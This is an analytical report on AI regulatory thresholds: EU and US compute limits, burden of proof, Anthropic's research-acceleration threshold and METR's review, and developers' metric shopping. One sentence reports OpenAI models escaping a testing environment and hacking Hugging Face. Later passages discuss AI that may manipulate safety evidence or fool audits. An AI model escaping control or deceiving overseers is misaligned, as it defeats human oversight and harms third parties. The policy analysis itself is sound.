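The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in September 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission has been under pressure to do so for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

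### Compute and company size in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

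If duties depend on revenue, a start-up and a large company could have different duties for equally dangerous models. Revenue is a reasonable measure of how much paperwork a company can afford but a poor measure of danger, especially if a small company releases a model's weights for anyone to download.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that combined the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold with the amount a developer had spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue threshold.

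SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal and designation procedures, so developers cannot use test results to exempt a large model, and officials cannot use them to cover a small one. Because capability plays no role in deciding which models the law covers, it cannot conflict with compute on that question. California's technology department must review the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

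### Who has to prove what before a model is blocked

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A law that let the government stop a release would have to assign the burden of proof. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The government would not first have to show that a model was dangerous. Congress could instead allow every release unless the government convinced a court that the model was dangerous.

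The choice matters most when the evidence conflicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems and two equally good, independent tests, a system that both tests flag has an 88% chance of being dangerous. The chance falls to 16.5% if only one test flags it and 0.5% if neither does.

Suppose the government must show that a system is more likely than not to be dangerous. It can then block the system only if both tests flag it (the all-trigger rule). If the developer must instead show that the chance of danger is below 5%, a single flag keeps the system off the market (the any-trigger rule). So when legislators assign the burden of proof, they also choose how to combine conflicting tests, even if they never discuss it.

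The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. If the government only had to show a 10% chance of danger, it could also block the disputed systems. For a catastrophe, a standard well below 50% is easy to defend, because a one-in-six chance of mass deaths is a good reason to delay a product. Identifying evidence that would give a court a reliable probability is much harder, because nobody knows the error rates of most AI safety tests.

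### Three thresholds with different jobs

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds are not substitutes for one another. They would use compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny and some precautionary security measures. Capability thresholds would then be the main trigger for further safeguards.

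A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions in theory, because a model's danger also depends on things outside it, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. But because estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to settle a decision, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

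A capability threshold could be calculated from an acceptable level of risk, but this is difficult because the result depends on how many people would try to cause harm. Suppose society will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that someone causes an epidemic with a particular virus. If 50 people a year would try, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI, the annual risk is about 0.05%. A model that doubled each person's chance would raise the risk to the limit, so the threshold should be a doubling. If only ten people would try, the starting risk is 0.01%, and the threshold should be a tenfold increase.

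The laboratory trial of novices ruled out a tenfold increase but not a doubling. The same result could therefore support opposite decisions depending on how many would-be attackers there are, which no test of a model can measure. Setting the risk threshold first at least makes the assumed number of attackers visible.

Dividing the work in this way resolves one kind of conflict. If regulators use compute only to choose which models to test, there is no contradiction when testing shows that a large model is weak. Koessler and colleagues approve of the EU's threshold because it mainly serves this purpose. They also approved of a 2023 US executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

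### Efficiency gains and a moving frontier

The usual objection to a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, matching a 2023 model that took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026, well below the EU threshold.

Developers train their best models with ever more compute, so a growing number of models cross a fixed compute threshold even though they are far behind the leaders. Over time, a fixed threshold produces more false alarms if the law aims to find the most advanced models, and more misses if it aims to find models above a fixed level of danger. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses, so whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's aim.

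The EU Act adopts the second aim. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the level required for "high-impact capabilities" is not fixed, so a model can lose that status when competitors improve. Suppose a late-2026 model is only as good at virology as OpenAI's o3, which outscored most experts in early 2025. Its provider could try to rebut the presumption by showing how far the model trails the newest ones, even though its advice on viruses would be as good as o3's was. A fixed capability threshold for each serious danger would avoid this problem, and the Commission already has the power to add benchmarks to the classification rules.

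### Distillation, modification and longer thinking

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce text or answers, then trains a smaller model on them. Under the Commission's counting rules, the developer must include the compute used to produce this data unless the data are publicly accessible, but need not include the compute used to train the teacher.

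Suppose a teacher model is trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, producing the data takes 10<sup>24</sup>, and training the small model takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The official total for the small model is 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than half the threshold, even though it may have learned much of what the teacher can do. Counting the teacher's compute as well would cover too much, because it would include every modest chatbot trained on a few answers from a leading model. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was a compromise. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

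A similar gap exists when one company modifies another's model. The Commission treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards or teaching it a specialised skill can take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

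Training compute does not include the compute used when people run a model. Many models give better answers if they can reason for longer, and a user can also run several copies and keep the best result. Capability tests can detect these gains, but only if the testers allow the model as much time and money as a determined user would. A test that allows one minute per problem might place a model below the threshold even if it could solve the same problems in a day, so a capability threshold should specify the time and money allowed as well as the score.

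### What a compute filter leaves untested

A compute filter followed by capability tests is an all-trigger rule, under which a model needs safeguards only if it exceeds the compute threshold and then fails the tests. A cheap benchmark followed by a laboratory trial works the same way.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. Of the 1,000, 200 are above the compute threshold, including 80 of the dangerous ones. The capability test's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9.

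| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, flagged by the test | 72 | 12 |
| Above the threshold, cleared by the test | 8 | 108 |
| Below the threshold, never tested | 20 | 780 |

If a regulator later learned which of the tested models were dangerous, it would find that the test had caught 90% of them. But the test caught only 72% of all dangerous models. Of the 28 it missed, 20 were never tested, so even a perfect capability test would have missed those 20.

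The filter cuts the number of tests from 1,000 to 200 and false alarms from 90 to 12. Testing every model would prevent 18 more misses but cause 78 more false alarms. Leaving aside the cost of testing, that is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

When only models above the compute threshold are tested, the tests can reveal large models with weak capabilities but not small models with dangerous ones. An untested small model has only the compute verdict, so no conflict can be recorded. A low number of recorded conflicts is therefore no evidence that the threshold is in the right place.

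Regulators could find out by testing a random sample of the models below the threshold. If they tested 100 of the 800 in the example, they would have about a 91% chance of flagging at least one dangerous model. They would also flag about ten safe ones, so they would need to test the dozen or so flagged models more thoroughly. They could test open-weight models without any company's cooperation, because anyone can download them. They could also prioritize models with many users, models distilled from a leading one and models with surprisingly high benchmark scores.

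Sampling would not reach models that companies do not release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, it was unclear whether the EU could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Huijts likewise argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models are mostly outside the Act. However, the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU. For other internal models, a lower compute threshold or a better capability test would make no difference, because the duties apply only to models on the market.

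## Anthropic, METR and the threshold for AI-accelerated research

EU law mostly leaves out models that companies use only internally, but companies can set their own thresholds for them. Anthropic has one for the point at which its own AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In February 2026, it judged that its best model was not close to automating that research. The independent evaluator METR then reviewed Anthropic's evidence and later measured the speed-up using internal data. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

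### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research, which it finds easier to assess than research on energy or weapons. Faster AI research could also bring all the other dangers sooner.

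Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- *Full substitution.* Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- *Dramatic acceleration.* Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

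Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. To double that rate, the company would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

The new rate has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. This condition matters because progress can speed up for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup came in April 2024, around the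 time of the first reasoning models, when AI systems still did little research.

An older baseline would make the threshold much easier to reach. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes the February version as referring to AI that "could compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". If Anthropic's models had followed Epoch's public trend, a pace 1.9 times the rate after April 2024 would be about 3.6 times the rate before then.

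Anthropic needs several finished models to observe a doubling, because it has to compare their scores with the old trend, so this evidence comes late. At double speed, a company that waits six months for clearer data makes a year's worth of ordinary progress while it waits. An expected doubling can trigger the threshold earlier, but it depends on a forecast that outsiders will find harder to check. Either an observed or an expected doubling is enough, so this part of the policy is an any-trigger rule. Anthropic makes the determination itself, so an outside evaluator's opinion that Anthropic has met the threshold has no formal effect.

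### Four ways to measure the speed-up

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI. The company and METR had to rely on indirect evidence.

| Metric | Result in 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research and programming tasks | Models had saturated most of them by February | The tests still include tasks that models cannot do |
| Survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 | No confirmed answer that it could probably replace an entry-level researcher | Staff can judge what a model could do with better tools |
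| Self-reported productivity | About 12 times as high as without AI | Staff know how long the work would otherwise have taken |
| Growth of a benchmark index | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The benchmarks represent the capabilities that matter |

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it cannot show which model is better. As with the virology benchmarks, high scores do not prove that the danger exists, although low scores could rule it out.

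The productivity figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into answering them (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

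METR's own 2025 trial gave it reason for doubt. In the trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but their working time had increased by 19%. The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI has made them faster or slower. It does not suggest that AI slows anyone down now, because the tools it tested are long out of date.

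Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem because it uses test scores, combining results from many benchmarks into a single number. That number now rises about 1.9 times as fast as it used to, so a rise of 10 points a year would have become about 19. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a pace of 1.9 corresponds to a 65-fold gain in a year, and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to gains of 27-fold to about 470-fold.

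METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the acceleration because it focuses on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index has also sometimes understated how fast models' real-world impact was growing, and some growth rates have risen further recently.

### Why a large personal speed-up can mean a small overall gain

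Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with five spent on programming and five on choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. If AI makes programming ten times as fast, programming takes half a week and the whole project takes five and a half weeks. That makes the project about 1.8 times as fast (10/5.5).

In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

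1/[(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*].

The table applies this to the twelvefold figure, and to the limiting case in which AI does its share instantly.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |

When AI makes the tasks it helps with twelve times faster, the project goes twice as fast only if those tasks make up about 55% of the work. Beyond a certain point, a better programming assistant makes little difference unless it also takes over some of the remaining work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or outperforming skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much weaker at deciding which goals to pursue.

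Anthropic's code output suggests that the bottleneck is not absolute. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this means researchers' total output has more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. A commenter on Kwa's post explains that if programming were half the job and could not replace any of the rest, the company could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the extra code partly replaces other work, for instance by letting people try more ideas, or that much of it is worth less. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

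A true gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power and easy ideas run out. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold speed-up of staff would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship held at higher levels, doubling the pace of progress would take a staff speed-up of about 5.6 times, and a true twelvefold speed-up would make progress 2.7 times as fast. Taken literally, the Slack polls would put Anthropic well over the threshold. Greenblatt wants outsiders to run such surveys in a form that allows comparison between companies.

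### The February report and METR's May review

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In it, the company argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Because most of the task tests were saturated, the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff.

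Survey respondents rated how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether 16 people thought the chance was 1% or 45%.

Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR objected to the miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it.

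In May, METR published its review of the February report. METR had no evidence that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it noted that following up only on the more worrying answers could bias the result. Staff could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a safety threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

A more serious objection in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was that showing AI cannot fully automate research does not show that it cannot greatly accelerate it. If AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields.

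METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field in the months since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the February evidence.

METR judged the evidence and the conclusion separately, so it could accept Anthropic's verdict without endorsing the survey as a way to reach the next one. It recommended a larger survey with an option such as "<1% chance". It also recommended figures that might give earlier warning, including how efficiently the company's algorithms used computing power.

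### From below two to about two

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the speed-up below 2x. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's published estimates then rose with each model, from at least 1.5x in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7x in the one for Haiku 5.5.

METR's staff had meanwhile begun a much deeper investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

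On 5 November, METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range is wider than the index's interval because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures. In a separate review, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

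METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR's best guess, though very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

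According to thezvi, the result surprised many specialists, including METR's team. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Anthropic's position changed within days. In a securities filing of 2 November, ahead of its stock market listing, the company said that it might soon reach the threshold. It had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

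### What changed the verdict

Both verdicts could be correct. Part of the change reflects real progress, since the February report concerned Opus 4.6, while METR's November assessment covered a period in which Anthropic had trained several stronger models. The questions also differed. Respondents to the February survey judged whether AI could replace a researcher, while METR measured how fast the company was progressing.

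The figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR added data from models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October. This data made it much less likely that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace, which was still arguable from public models alone. Outsiders could not have included the unreleased models without Anthropic's help.

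Better data still did not show that the rate had doubled. The estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of two, and its interval extends well to either side. If the interval is treated as a rough guide to probability, the chance that the true figure is at least two is about 40%. The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be about whether the rate has doubled. If a doubling must be more likely than not, Anthropic has not met the threshold, but if the company must show that the chance is below 5%, 40% is far too high.

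A second disagreement could arise over how to define the baseline. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate because of other improvements, so its actual rate is about 1.7 times the rate without AI. The policy can be read as requiring twice the rate without AI, and on that reading METR's central estimate falls short.

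On a looser reading, the threshold is met as long as the company's old rate has doubled and AI plausibly explains much of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR seems to have read the policy this way, writing that the "threshold has already been crossed". Her comment, which thezvi quotes, was a personal reading of the report and the policy.

Anthropic avoided both questions by relying on the word "expect". If the rate is close to two and rising, the company can reasonably expect it to pass two, whichever baseline it uses. The August and November verdicts therefore differ partly because Anthropic moved from estimating the current rate to forecasting it. METR's findings made that forecast easier to defend, but no public evidence shows how much they influenced the decision.

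I think this was a sensible use of the clause, but it is also a convenient one.

It let Anthropic accept the duties that come with the threshold without conceding that any existing model had crossed it. A false alarm would also waste fairly little effort, because the duties are mostly security and monitoring work that the company had planned anyway.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

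Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

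The second reason is serious, since a technique that doubles one company's pace could do the same for its rivals. But it supports withholding the evidence only from competitors. A government body could examine the full report in confidence, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

For METR, the drawback is that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders who would have weighed it differently cannot do so. The redactions also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

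Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's May review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. A separate agreement announced in October gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff. Under this agreement, Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports.

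McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its speed and its position under the scaling policy. The 10 November filing gave the company's verdict on the policy in one line, which is not enough to compare Anthropic's forecast with METR's estimate.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Under its scaling policy, the company plans to do the following:

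- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security, aimed at protection against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings and by testing whether its audits can be fooled;
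- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined;
- publish risk reports on the progress and findings of this work, with review by at least one qualified and disinterested outside party.

The policy also recommends that, at this point, all developers make a strong case that neither states nor company employees, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models do not have dangerous goals. Developers should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since those systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace.

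Anthropic declared the threshold met before several of its own preparations were due, so some of the work may come late. According to thezvi, the roadmap Anthropic published in February set targets of January 2027 for first-rate internal attack testing and for "moving towards" comprehensive logging, and July 2027 for broad security improvements. Anthropic had expected that automated research could arrive as early as the beginning of 2027.

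thezvi also objects that these measures deal with theft, misuse and existing flaws in models, but not with the main danger of automated research, which is that capabilities could grow faster than anyone can make them safe. The logs and alignment assessments could help people notice such a problem, but none of the listed duties limits the pace. Anthropic has told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It is considering a change to the policy to preserve human control over that work, UA.News reports.

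## How the choice of metrics changes developers' behaviour

The earlier calculations of misses and false alarms assumed that a regulator sets the tests and sees every result. In practice, the developer often chooses the tests, hires the evaluators or decides which results to publish. The best way for it to exploit that freedom depends on the rule for combining results.

### How developers can get round each rule

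If a regulator lets a developer release a system after one clean result, the developer of a dangerous system can order tests until one clears it. This is metric shopping, which means choosing or reporting the metric or evaluator that gives the verdict one wants. If each test wrongly clears a dangerous system 20% of the time and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one of *n* tests clears it is 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

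| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one clears a dangerous system | 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

A developer can repeat a test until it gets a clean result and report only that one, without falsifying anything. A regulator who sees only the clean result cannot tell whether it was the first attempt or the fifth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a test clears 90% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. If each developer orders one test, 810 safe systems and 20 dangerous ones get a clean result, so 2.4% of the cleared systems are dangerous. If each developer orders up to five independent tests, almost all the safe systems and 67 dangerous ones get a clean result. About 7% of the cleared systems are then dangerous, not far below the 10% base rate.

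If one bad result is enough to trigger safeguards and testing is voluntary, a developer can only lose by ordering a test, because even a safe system can trigger the safeguards through a false alarm. The regulator can remove the incentive to avoid testing by ordering the tests itself or by treating a missing result as a bad one.

A published gap between groups can help a rejected applicant sue, which gives employers a reason not to publish audits of their hiring tools. New York's audit law offers some evidence that they act on it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. A missing report does not prove a violation, because the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which employers had nothing to audit and which preferred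 not to publish.

When a regulator requires a minimum average across metrics, developers have an incentive to improve whichever metric takes the least work. Suppose a model scores 80 for refusing plainly harmful requests and 60 for resisting disguised ones, and it needs an average of 80. Each extra point takes one week of work on plain requests and four weeks on disguised ones. The developer can pass in 20 weeks by raising the first score to 100 and leaving the second at 60. If the regulator instead required at least 80 on each metric, the developer would have to spend 80 weeks on disguised requests, which a determined attacker would use.

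### Two tasks, one of them measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why rewarding one task can damage another. They use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, but critics prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test leaves out.

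Suppose an AI company's safety team has 100 hours to divide between raising a published refusal score and looking for failures that no metric covers. Both tasks are essential, so let the value of the work be the product of the hours spent on each. On a fixed salary, the team doesn't mind how it divides its time, so it splits it equally, as the company asks, and the value is 50 × 50, or 2,500. If the company then pays a bonus for the refusal score, the team spends all 100 hours on it, and the value falls to zero. The bonus might persuade the team to work another 40 hours, but these would go to the refusal score too, so the value would still be zero.

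Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract in such a case, even if the worker is indifferent to financial risk. For less extreme cases, they derive how strong the reward should be. If the measured task can be measured exactly and the other cannot be measured at all, their formula amounts to

reward = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *d* × *B*<sub>2</sub>,

where *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The table uses values of 10 and 8.

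| Unmeasured work displaced (*d*) | Best reward per unit of measured work |
|---|---|
| −0.25 (the tasks help each other) | 12 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0 |

When *d* is negative, doing the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, so a strong reward for the measured work helps both. For example, training a model to resist disguised requests might also uncover failures nobody had thought to look for. The reward should be weaker if the measure is noisy, because a cautious worker has to be compensated when pay depends partly on luck.

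A regulator that attaches heavy consequences to one score offers developers a strong reward for improving it. Under the model, lighter consequences may be better when important risks are unmeasured and work on them needs the same staff. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that people do some useful work without a bonus. An AI company under pressure to release products might cut both measured and unmeasured safety work if nobody checked either, so removing the metric could be worse than keeping a distorting one.

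### When a second metric helps

A second metric helps most when it covers what the first leaves out. For example, counting wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers removes the reward for refusing everything. In the model, measuring the neglected task better also makes it safer to reward the other task strongly.

The weights still affect how developers spend their time. If staff can move freely between two tasks, they will put all their time into the one that adds more to the weighted total per hour. Suppose an hour on the first task adds two points to its score, while an hour on the second adds one point to its own. With equal weights, staff will work only on the first task. They will spend time on the second only if its score has at least twice the weight.

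A second metric can also make things worse. Another refusal benchmark would increase the reward for refusing and leave developers even less time to look for unknown failures. In that case, separating the work may be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI company could keep a separate team for unmeasured dangers, with a budget that does not depend on any score.

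### Shopping for credit ratings and fairness metrics

Borrowers who bought a third credit rating mostly when it could lift them above the investment-grade line were seeking a favourable rating, and the agencies have an incentive to provide one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of this incentive. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the business-oriented team that issued ratings of complex debt securities was less accurate than the team that monitored existing ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of a company differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

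In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would be paid upfront. An agency that is paid whatever it concludes has less to lose from giving an unfavourable rating. But the borrower still chooses which agencies to ask, so an agency known for leniency can expect more work.

Developers can exploit fairness metrics in similar ways. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2024) distinguishes between searching for a metric that makes a system look fair and keeping the metric but changing which groups are compared. The vendor of COMPAS could use the first method by reporting the four-point gap in predictive value and omitting the gap of about 20 points in false positive rates. A company could use the second by reporting results for men and women but not for racial groups.

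A law can prevent both by specifying the metric and the groups in advance, as New York's law on hiring tools does. But every developer then works towards the chosen metric, even those whose systems have a different problem.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before its Llama 4 release in 2025, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested ten, and academic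 laboratories tested none.

Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality because luck affects each score. To show this, researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it keeps only its best score. The intervals were roughly ±21 points, and with that much uncertainty the best score among 27 identical copies would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

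LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which implies more precise scores than in the experiment with identical copies. It adds that the effect disappears as new users vote. LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation is also fair, because the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper is inconsistent about that gain. It gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

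The two sides also disagree about fairness between companies. LMArena says that it lets any provider test as many versions as its system can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that multiple versions are allowed, which suggests that the policy had not been clear. Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

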